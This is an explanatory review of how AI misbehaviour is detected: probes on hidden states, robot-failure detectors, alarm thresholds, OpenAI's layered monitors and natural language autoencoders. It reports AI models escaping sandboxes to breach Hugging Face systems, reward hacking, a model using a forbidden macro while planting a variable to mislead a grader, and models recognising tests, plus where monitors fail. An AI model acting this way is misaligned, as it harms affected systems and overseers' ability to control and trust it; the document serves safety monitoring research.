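| | Averaging probe | Sliding-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
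| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 55.4% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 27.4% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 20.7% |

The sliding-window probe had an error of 2.64% on the study's weighted measure, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 3.71% for Flash-Lite. The margins of error are wide, but the probe came close to a full language model and costs almost nothing to run. Sending only the probe's uncertain cases to Flash reduced the error further.

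The new design largely solved the problem of length, but other changes to the input still caused errors. The probe missed five times as many disguised attacks as plain ones. It also missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data had included such attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A request inside a screenshot would be another change of input, so a team would have to measure the probe's performance on screenshots before relying on it.

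### Detecting a robot's mistakes

Hidden states can also help to detect unintended failures. A vision-language-action model is a multimodal model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. In a typical failure, the robot misses an object and carries on as if it were holding it.

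SAFE is a small network that reads the model's last-layer hidden states. The researchers trained it on successful and failed attempts at several tasks. One version gives each step a risk between 0 and 1 and adds up the risks as the attempt goes on. This total rises even when all goes well, so the threshold has to rise too:

threshold at step t = average total of successful attempts at step t + margin

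The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of successful attempts to limit how often new successful attempts set off the alarm. Suppose the average total for successful attempts is 4 by step 40 and 10 by step 100, and the margin is 3 both times. A total of 8 would set off the alarm at step 40 but not at step 100. The limit on false alarms holds only if new attempts resemble those used to set the margin.

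In simulations with several models, this version averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training and 0.78 on new ones, where the best competing method reached 0.74. It added less than a millisecond per step. The alarm may go off before a person watching the recording would say the attempt had failed, which would leave time to stop the robot or hand over control.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, improved on SAFE by changing how the detector learns. SAFE's training labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. Park and colleagues instead compare the highest score s in a failed attempt with the highest in a successful one:

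loss = max(0, m − max s(failed) + max s(successful))

The loss is zero once the failed attempt's peak is higher by at least the margin m, so the detector can learn for itself which steps matter. A second term encourages scores to stay high after the sharpest rise. On a real robot doing unfamiliar kitchen tasks, this detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful attempts) was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for SAFE.

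They also compared their detector with Qwen3-VL-8B, which watched the camera images and judged whether the robot had failed. In simulation, the internal detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.843 and took 0.001 seconds per step, while Qwen reached 0.712 and took 2.343 seconds. The difference in speed is decisive for a moving robot, but the accuracy gap is harder to interpret because the internal detector had learned from labelled attempts and Qwen had only a written instruction. A single mistaken judgement by Qwen was also enough to count a whole attempt as a failure.

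In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found that SAFE's thresholds became unreliable when the scene or the wording of the instruction changed. They added attempts with extra objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data, then measured the effect with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot running a model called π0, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. This was still below the 0.73 that a detector would have scored by always predicting failure, because more than half of the attempts failed. With π0-FAST, a related model, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

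A monitor can also work without access to the model, by tracking only the robot's movements. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested this in simulation with three small control models. The frequency of direction reversals predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.93, and the check took about 13 microseconds per step. Counting movements that were too fast, a common safety check, gave only 0.41 to 0.69. These AUROCs use measurements from whole attempts, so they don't show how early an alarm would come. This kind of monitor also can't detect when a robot moves smoothly towards the wrong object.

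The detectors described so far judge what the robot has already done. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that predicts the result of a proposed movement, so the monitor can estimate the movement's risk before the robot makes it.

### Filters outside the model

The usual alternative is a filter outside the model. An input filter checks the request, and an output filter checks the answer. Either can be a small classifier or a general-purpose model instructed to do the check, like GPT-4.1 Mini in the SALLIE comparison.

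| | Hidden-state detector | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decision | Before the first word of the answer | Before the first word, if the service waits for it | Once part of the answer exists |
| Main cost | A probe or a search through stored examples | Another model reads every request | Another model reads every answer |
| Can catch | Patterns like those in its examples | Requests that look harmful | Harmful answers, including those to innocent-looking requests |
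| Access needed | The model's hidden states | The requests | The answers, and often the requests and images |

If a disguised request leads to an openly harmful answer, an output filter can detect the harm from the answer alone. It can also ignore attacks that the model has already refused. But if an answer takes six seconds to write, a service that waits for the complete text keeps the user waiting six seconds, while one that shows the text as it is written may reveal harmful parts before the filter reacts. A filter that runs after a robot has moved or an agent has sent an email can't prevent that action.

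Filters for multimodal models also need access to the images. In tests by Azov and colleagues, a filter that looked for unusual wording in the accompanying text missed every image attack. Output filters that read only the answer have the same problem. "Yes, you can take both" is harmless as text, but it may be dangerous if the user's photograph shows two medicines that interact. Azov and colleagues compared SALLIE mainly with input checks and did not test a filter that checks whether the finished answer is harmful, so their results don't show whether SALLIE would catch more than such a filter.

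Access to the model often determines the choice, because a customer of a closed model can filter its own requests and answers but cannot read the model's hidden states. Azov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, running a small open model in front of the closed one and reading the open model's hidden states. SALLIE would then be an input filter that could flag a suspicious screenshot but could not show how the closed model had interpreted it.

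## Setting alarm thresholds and passing cases to costlier checks

More than half of the inputs in Azov and colleagues' test of SALLIE were attacks, but almost every request to a public service is harmless. A detector can have the same error rates there as in the test and still raise mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are bad. Suppose also that its probe catches 94% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of the good ones. Each day it raises

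0.94 × 1,000 = 940 correct alarms

0.087 × 999,000 ≈ 86,900 false alarms

Only about 1% of the 87,900 alarms are correct. If a person spent ten minutes on each alarm, the service would need about 1,830 reviewers working eight hours a day.

The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. With π for the share of sessions that are bad (the base rate), d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate,

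precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

A better detection rate barely helps here, since catching every bad session would raise precision only from 1.07% to 1.14%. Reducing false positives helps much more. With the error rates of Kramár and colleagues' sliding-window probe on short prompts (0.7% false positives and 8.6% misses), about 12% of alarms would be correct at the same base rate. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the proportion of bad cases.

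Base rates in research can differ greatly from those in live use. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward for a task without doing what its developer wanted. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open models on three agent benchmarks. The invented probe above would be right in 92% of its alarms at a base rate of 50%. Such benchmarks can show that a probe responds to reward hacking, but precision measured on them would greatly overstate the probe's precision in a service where cheating is rare.

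Goodfire's work also suggests a possible source of some false alarms. The researchers found a direction for reward hacking using simple, artificial code examples, then looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in real work. A user who asks for an essay on that subject might therefore set off an alarm even though the model isn't cheating.

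The true base rate in live use is hard to find out, but OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents gives a rough idea. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT 5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports tens of millions of sessions, which implies at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions. These figures are second-hand and count alerts, not confirmed misbehaviour, but they suggest that a base rate of 0.1% may well be too high for serious cases.

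### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a stricter threshold on the same probe lowers the detection rate from 94% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 8.7% to 5.5%. The service now misses 10 more bad sessions a day but raises about 32,000 fewer false alarms. Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens after an alarm.

If a person spends ten minutes on every alarm, the looser threshold adds 5,300 hours of work a day, or 530 hours for each additional bad session it catches. Few organisations would accept that. If each alarm only sends the session to another model, for one cent, catching those 10 additional bad sessions costs $320 a day, or $32 each. That would be cheap if the bad sessions are attempts to break into other companies' computers. If each alarm blocks the user's answer, the looser threshold annoys 32,000 more customers a day, which is harder to put a price on.

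A team can set a threshold by scoring a sample of harmless sessions and choosing the score that only the permitted share of them exceeds. The smaller that share is, the larger the sample has to be. If the target is 0.1%, the threshold would depend on a single session in a sample of 1,000. In a sample of 100,000, about 100 sessions would exceed the threshold, and the false-alarm rate would be accurate to within about 20%. The sample also has to resemble live traffic, because a threshold can fail on new inputs, as SALLIE's did on harmless images with Phi-3.5.

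Images and text therefore need separate false-alarm counts. Suppose a tenth of the service's million sessions contain an image, and that SALLIE's false-positive rates from its tests on Phi-3.5 apply, at 11% for images and 0.5% for text. The image sessions would produce 11,000 false alarms and the text sessions 4,500, so a tenth of the traffic would cause about 70% of the false alarms. The overall false-positive rate would be about 1.6%, which might look acceptable on its own.

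Some teams may prefer to set the threshold by how many cases they can review, for example by flagging the 5% of sessions with the highest scores each day. This keeps the workload steady, but the number of alarms no longer shows whether anything has changed. If bad sessions doubled overnight, the monitor would still flag 5%, so these teams should also record how many sessions exceed a fixed score.

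### A second check on every alarm

Suppose another model now reviews each of the 87,900 alarms. It keeps 95% of the correct ones and 2% of the false ones, which leaves

0.95 × 940 = 893 correct alarms

0.02 × 86,900 ≈ 1,740 false alarms

Precision rises from 1% to 34%, and the number of human reviewers falls from about 1,830 to 55. Two imperfect checks can improve precision this much because each flag multiplies the odds that a session is bad. The odds start at 1 to 999. A flag from the probe multiplies them by 94/8.7, or 10.8, and a flag from the second check multiplies them by 95/2, or 47.5, which brings them to about 1 to 2.

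The table shows the share of alarms that are correct after the probe, after the second check, and after a third check with the same error rates as the second.

| Base rate | Probe | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 84% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 34% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 5% | 71% |

Every check also misses some bad sessions. At a base rate of 0.1%, the probe alone misses 60 of the 1,000 bad sessions, two checks miss 107 and three miss 152. A later check can't recover a case that an earlier one has dismissed, which is a good reason to set the first threshold low and leave precision to the later checks.

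The multiplication works only if the second check's error rates apply to the cases it receives. A team might measure a 2% false-positive rate on ordinary sessions, but many of the sessions that the probe flags may involve legitimate security work, which could trigger false positives in the second check too. If the second check kept 10% of the probe's false alarms, about 8,700 would remain and precision would be 9%, not 34%. The team should measure the second check on sessions that the probe has already flagged.

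Shared evidence can also cause a chain of checks to lose its most valuable alarms. Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss. If the second check reads only the reasoning, it will tend to dismiss those cases as false alarms. Giving it the agent's actions as well would help when the misbehaviour is visible in them.

The saving in computation can be large. In this example, the second model reads only 8.8% of sessions. Research at other companies supports the design. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation, and that probes worked well as the first of two stages. Two later studies combine a probe with a larger classifier: Kramár and colleagues' study and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which is about jailbreaks,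 mainly those involving dangerous weapons. A review of both, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), finds that such combinations can greatly reduce computation and also reduce errors.

A system that passes only some sessions from a probe to a larger model can be cheaper and make fewer errors than the larger model reading everything. This may be because the two detectors make different mistakes, so the probe's evidence helps the larger model. A team can set two thresholds on the probe. For example, it might clear sessions that score below 0.2, block those above 0.98 immediately, and send the rest to the larger model. Immediate blocking suits cases where waiting is dangerous, as with a moving robot, but it needs a very low false-positive rate because no later check corrects mistakes.

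### Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions

A chain of checks gives no information about the bad sessions that the probe missed. One remedy is to also send the second model a random sample of the sessions that the probe didn't flag. In the example, there are about 912,000 of these, of which 60 are bad. A 5% sample would contain about 45,600 sessions, including 3 bad ones on average, and would raise the second model's workload by about half, from 87,900 sessions to 133,500.

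The sample is for estimating how many bad sessions the probe misses. Each bad session in it stands for 20 among the unflagged sessions, so finding 3 suggests that the probe missed 60. But the count could easily have been 1 or 7 by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175 missed sessions, which corresponds to a detection rate between 84% and 99%. Even if the sample of 45,600 contained no bad sessions, the rule of three would still allow for as many as 60 among all the sessions that the probe passed.

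The estimate improves with time. Over 30 days, the sample would contain about 90 bad sessions, enough to estimate the detection rate at between about 93% and 95% if nothing changed during the month. A team could then notice if the rate fell to 85%, but would find it much harder to notice that the probe misses one uncommon kind of misbehaviour. If that kind occurs five times in a month and the probe misses it each time, there is a 77% chance that the sample contains none of them.

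The sample also does little to prevent harm directly, since 95% of the missed sessions stay outside it. A smaller sample is even less likely to catch a given case. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison by a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that Anthropic reviewed part of its traffic only through a 0.2% sample. That part included the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. At 0.2%, each session has a 1 in 500 chance of review, so if the traffic contained 60 bad sessions, the chance of seeing at least one would be 11%.

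The second check's own errors can badly distort the estimate. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions, it will flag about 910 of them in the sample, plus the 3 bad ones. Multiplying the total by 20 would give an estimate of more than 18,000 sessions missed by the probe. So the team has to investigate the flagged sessions before counting them. A third check that keeps 2% of the false alarms would leave about 21 sessions a day, few enough for people to read.

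The opposite error is harder to discover. If the second check recognises only half of the cases that the probe misses, the estimate falls from 60 to 30 and the probe looks better than it is. If neither the probe nor the second check can recognise a harmful instruction inside a screenshot, checking the sample will not reveal those cases. To discover this error, people would have to read some sessions that no monitor has flagged, or add known bad sessions and count how many the chain catches.

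A team can find more missed cases for the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 40 of the 60 missed sessions are among the 100,000 that scored just below it. Reviewing 30% of that group and 1.9% of the others takes the same 45,600 reviews as an even sample but finds about 12 bad sessions instead of 3. To estimate the total, the team weights each bad session it finds by the inverse of its chance of selection, which is about 3.3 near the threshold and 52 elsewhere. But the uneven sample contains fewer low-scoring sessions, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour could well score low, so an even sample seems better for finding out whether the probe misses such misbehaviour.

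### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses an even 5% sample in a monitoring system that also begins with probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers followed by human response. Most of the system's work concerns agents, which act through tools over many steps. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) gives a detailed account of the layers:

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
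|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's hidden states | Flags as many suspicious cases as possible, at the price of false alarms |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use | Judges the agent's conduct with the context the agent had when it acted |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history | Reconstructs what happened, and can run code in an isolated environment |
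| 3: automated investigation | Network records and other logs, alongside the transcript | Decides whether to alert a person; used for sensitive work |

One version of the investigating agent looks for security incidents that may require someone to step in, and the other looks for behaviour that alignment researchers would want to study. OpenAI sends the 5% sample from layer 0 to layer 1 because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

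Some of the most important traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI does this for reinforcement learning runs for frontier models (training that rewards the model for its results) and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks these sessions at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

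In the invented example, if the second model read all million sessions without the probe and kept the same error rates, it would catch 950 bad sessions instead of about 896. It would also do 7.5 times as much reading and raise about 20,000 false alarms instead of 2,650. That may be worthwhile for a model still in training, where one missed case could be very serious, but hidden states would then play no part in the first screening of that traffic.

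The most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. But false alarms limit when OpenAI can page someone. According to Diario TI, only alerts about frontier training can page a responder at any hour. OpenAI restricts pages for other traffic to working hours and has turned them off for internal Codex use. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Precision would then matter more, because any false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would stop legitimate work.

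*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, a separate system for research work that prevents further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Most of the delay between a bad action and the end of a job would therefore come from detecting and reviewing the action.

Another version of the system monitors customers' tool use with the OpenAI models that pose the greatest cybersecurity risk. It can pause a conversation and notify a business customer, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. An automatic pause affects the customer directly, so the right threshold may differ from the one for internal traffic, even with the same detector.

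### A replay of a known incident

OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations.

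The company later replayed the recorded activity with the new monitors switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident, so the team would have had plenty of time to stop them.

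OpenAI ran this test itself, on a known case. The people who improved the monitors already knew what had happened, so they could have designed them to catch this kind of behaviour. Even without that advantage, one success in one attempt is weak evidence of how often the system works. A system that detected only 5% of such cases would still pass a single test one time in 20. The replay also doesn't measure false alarms, because it covers an incident rather than weeks of ordinary traffic.

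A live case in September is better evidence, because nobody knew about it in advance. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. If frontier training already skipped the probes by then, the reviewer probably made the first detection, and the case would be no evidence that reading hidden states works. A reported success also doesn't show how many similar cases went unnoticed.

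OpenAI evaluates its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It found that reviewers based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those based on two other models, Terra and Luna, though it had tuned the instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that the company doesn't publish the detection rates, so readers can't work out the precision of the system or any layer. These rates are difficult to measure on live traffic even for OpenAI, which couldn't confidently measure how many cases its earlier system missed, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

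Diario TI's account of OpenAI's system reports no test on image inputs, and Goodfire doesn't mention images when describing its probes' results on agent benchmarks. Agents that operate software from screenshots are already in use, and both sets of probes might work on them. But until someone measures the false-positive rate on harmless screenshots, a team can't calculate how many alarms to expect or choose a sensible threshold.

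## When internal readings and outputs disagree

A reviewer who follows up a probe's alarm may find nothing wrong with the model's answers. The alarm may be false, or the model may have changed in a way that those answers don't show. A model can also give a harmful answer while every internal reading is normal.

### A hidden preference that reaches only some outputs

Amjith and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-VL, the student, on number sequences from a teacher model. This moved the student's hidden states for unrelated images towards the teacher's favourite, a well-documented internal change that is easy to miss in the outputs. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

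The size of the movement is

shift = (h̄(student) − h̄(original)) · d / ‖d‖²

Here h̄ is a model's average hidden state over 160 unrelated images. For a student of a cat-loving teacher, d is the original model's average hidden state over photographs of cats minus its average over photographs of other animals. This measure gave 10% in the earlier bus example.

Training on numbers doesn't cause the shift by itself. In five students whose teacher had no favourite, the average shift towards the same animals and colours was −0.08%. But students of a teacher that hated owls or crimson shifted about as far towards them as students of one that loved them. A shift towards "weapons" would therefore show that the subject had become more prominent in the hidden states, but not what the model would do about it.

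To test whether the change affected any outputs, the researchers used Qwen-Image, an image generator that uses Qwen3-VL-8B to process its written prompts. They replaced Qwen3-VL-8B with a student and left the rest of the generator unchanged. The two columns below are based on sets of animals that only partly overlap.

| Hidden favourite | Average internal shift | Change in share of generated images showing it (points) |
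|---|---|---|
| Animals | 5.0% | +4.2 to +9.4, depending on the animal and prompt |
| Colours | 5.9% | +0.6 |
| Art styles | 9.0% | +0.8 |
| Patterns | 23.8% | −1.6 |

Patterns had by far the largest internal shift but didn't appear more often in the images. The effect of a change seems to depend on where in the prompt it occurs. Training had added roughly the same vector to every token. The researchers took the change that the word "crimson" makes to the prompt "A dress" and applied it either to the word "dress" alone or evenly to the whole prompt. It produced the colour when applied to "dress" alone, but little of it when spread evenly. An animal, however, could appear even when they spread the change evenly.

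The colour students' other outputs had changed, although this test did not show it. When the researchers asked which animal or colour a scene brought to mind, all 30 animal and colour students gave their own favourite a higher probability than students with other favourites did. In another test, where a picture gradually became clearer, 26 of the 30 recognised their favourite earlier than the others. So a team that finds normal outputs after an internal alarm has learned only about the kinds of output it tested.

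### Naming the preference from the weights

Amjith and colleagues also found a way to identify the favourite without running the student at all. Their weight lens gives each candidate word w the score

s(w) = Σ ‖τ(w)ᵀ ΔW‖²

τ(w) is a direction of length 1 for the word, taken from the original model. ΔW is what LoRA added to a weight matrix (BA in the earlier formula), and the sum covers the matrices that write to the residual stream in nine layers. Suppose ΔW has the rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0.1). If the direction for "owl" is (1, 0), its score is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If the direction for "bus" is (0, 1), its score is 0.01, so the update writes far more strongly along "owl".

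The lens ranked the favourite first among 12,688 English words for 24 of the 30 students, and in the top ten for all 30. In the other six, "kitten" came first for five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. The 24 included 14 of the 15 colour students, whose generated images had looked almost normal. The lens scores also separated students with a favourite from those without one almost perfectly.

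The method worked less well for students of teachers that hated something. Their highest-scoring words were negative ones such as "coward", and the hated thing never reached the top ten. When the researchers offered phrases such as "hate owl" as candidates, the correct phrase ranked first for 11 of 19 students. The method also needs both sets of weights. Each of these students had learned one simple trait, whereas a routine update changes many things at once, which would probably make the list of words harder to interpret.

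### Turning a hidden state into text

A weight lens can't show what a model is computing during a particular conversation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method for this that Anthropic uses in its checks before release. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a single hidden state in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the average of

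‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the hidden state, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. If always guessing the average hidden state gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, it explains 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%, of the variation. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 60% to 80%.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another model, because some runs without this step ended in garbled text. They also checked whether the two models were using a private code. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

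### Test recognition that a model does not mention

Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that a model had recognised a test, which output checks can't easily detect. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the published example, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaved well because it had recognised a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

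To measure this across 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript, ran the NLA on each token and had another model grade the resulting texts. They flagged a transcript if even one text mentioned being tested. If one text in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, this rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. As a control, they used 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. The method flagged two of these (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

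The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. With only 50 control transcripts, the true noise floor could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so rates just above 5% are weak evidence. The higher rates are stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

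Two experiments support this reading. Pushing the hidden states towards test recognition raised the NLA rate, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, although several differences were within the noise. The rates are still useful only for comparison, since flagging 26% of transcripts doesn't mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested.

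In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Its written output didn't mention a grader, but the NLA text described the variable as a trick to mislead one. A filter that relied on the variable would have passed the script, though a person could have found the macro by reading the code, without an NLA.

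### Invented details in the text

NLA text often contains wrong details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, statements about general themes are right about 64% of the time and specific details 24%. Given a text about Korean history, for instance, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLA text were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a true remark about the model's own processing could also count as unsupported. The NLA text was still useful, since another model that read only this text could pick the true continuation of the source from ten options at least 96% of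 the time.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) helps to explain this. Using one released natural language autoencoder (NLA), Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could match a hidden state to the right description. The true description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version with one false claim in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which is within 1.6 standard errors of chance. Training doesn't require the verbaliser to rule out similar but false descriptions. If the same weakness affects claims about intentions, which Denamganaï didn't test, NLA text might show that a model is processing a request about explosives but not whether it is about to help.

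Readers can check claims about the source text against the source, but not claims about what the model is thinking. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur at neighbouring tokens and tries to confirm them by other means. Better training may also help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy rose substantially. Using these rewards and penalties throughout training made the text vague.

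An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so even a single transcript of more than 10,000 tokens is too long to read in full with one. NLAs are therefore better suited to investigating an alarm than to raising one. The evaluations described here used text and code. Two of the released NLAs are for Gemma 3, which accepts images, so outside researchers could test how well these NLAs describe image tokens.

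### Harmful outputs with normal readings

A monitor may lack a concept for what went wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the model that scores answers during training. That training produced odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits but none for the motive behind them, so an investigator relying on it could see "chocolate in recipes" and miss the reason.

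A probe for harmful intent also won't flag an answer that is simply wrong. If a model hasn't learned that two medicines in a photograph interact, it may advise the user to take both, and its hidden states will contain no harmful intent.

A monitor can also miss something by reading the wrong layer or the wrong tokens. In the chocolate-loving model, an NLA reading just before the middle layer mentioned reward models and sometimes named the invented study that had taught the model about them. Another NLA, reading two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned particular habits but never the motive. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6's written reasoning mentioned a test more often than the NLA text did, partly because the NLA read only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long. If 10 of 3,000 tokens carried the signal, a random 50 would include any of them only about 15% of the time.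 But the NLA text showed no sign of a test even for tokens right beside the written mention, and the researchers don't know why.

A probe in the right place may still have learned the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe that worked in conversations with an ally but failed in conversations with a rival, where the model never answered truthfully. A second probe, fitted to both kinds of conversation, recovered the truth perfectly. The model was presumably about to give the true answer when talking to an ally, so the first probe could have learned to detect either the truth or the model's upcoming answer.

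Some faults lie outside the part of the system that the monitor reads. In August 2025, Anthropic's servers began producing faulty answers from several Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week. InfoQ (2025) reports that a separate compiler bug affected the step that picks the most probable tokens, and that requests to Haiku 3.5 were affected for almost two weeks.

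The model chooses a token after computing the last hidden state, so a probe would probably have given a normal reading when the error occurred. Later readings might have looked odd, because the wrong token becomes part of the input for the next token. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any internal readings. The company fixed the first bug by undoing the change and added tests that check outputs for unexpected characters. These answers were mostly a nuisance, but the same kind of fault could put a wrong digit in a medicine dose.

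### Why a readable concept may have no effect

A probe trained to detect fire engines may give weight to redness if nearly all the fire engines in its training photographs are red. Removing redness from the hidden state would then lower the probe's score, but the model might still answer "fire engine" because it recognised the ladder. The probe's score correlates with the model's answer, but part of what the probe measures doesn't cause that answer.

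Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in Gemma-2-9B, using only text. They told the model to give false answers about whether statements were true, and used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe into features. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most heavily, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

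The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as far as removing the shared ones. An intervention could therefore make a monitor's reading look better while barely changing the model's behaviour. In a stricter test, where the researchers chose features on half the statements and removed them on the other half, the difference in answers changed was smaller, at 12% for shared features and 9% for probe-only ones.

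A correlate can still be good enough for an alarm. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. This improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but slightly lowered accuracy at detecting concepts, from 93.8% to 90.4%, because the directions with little effect were helping detection. However, a correlation may no longer hold when inputs change or developers fine-tune the model, just as the fire-engine probe would fail on yellow fire engines.

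*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues for combining a reading with an intervention, as the removal tests on spatial features did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing NLA text. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt noted that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's own hidden states. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

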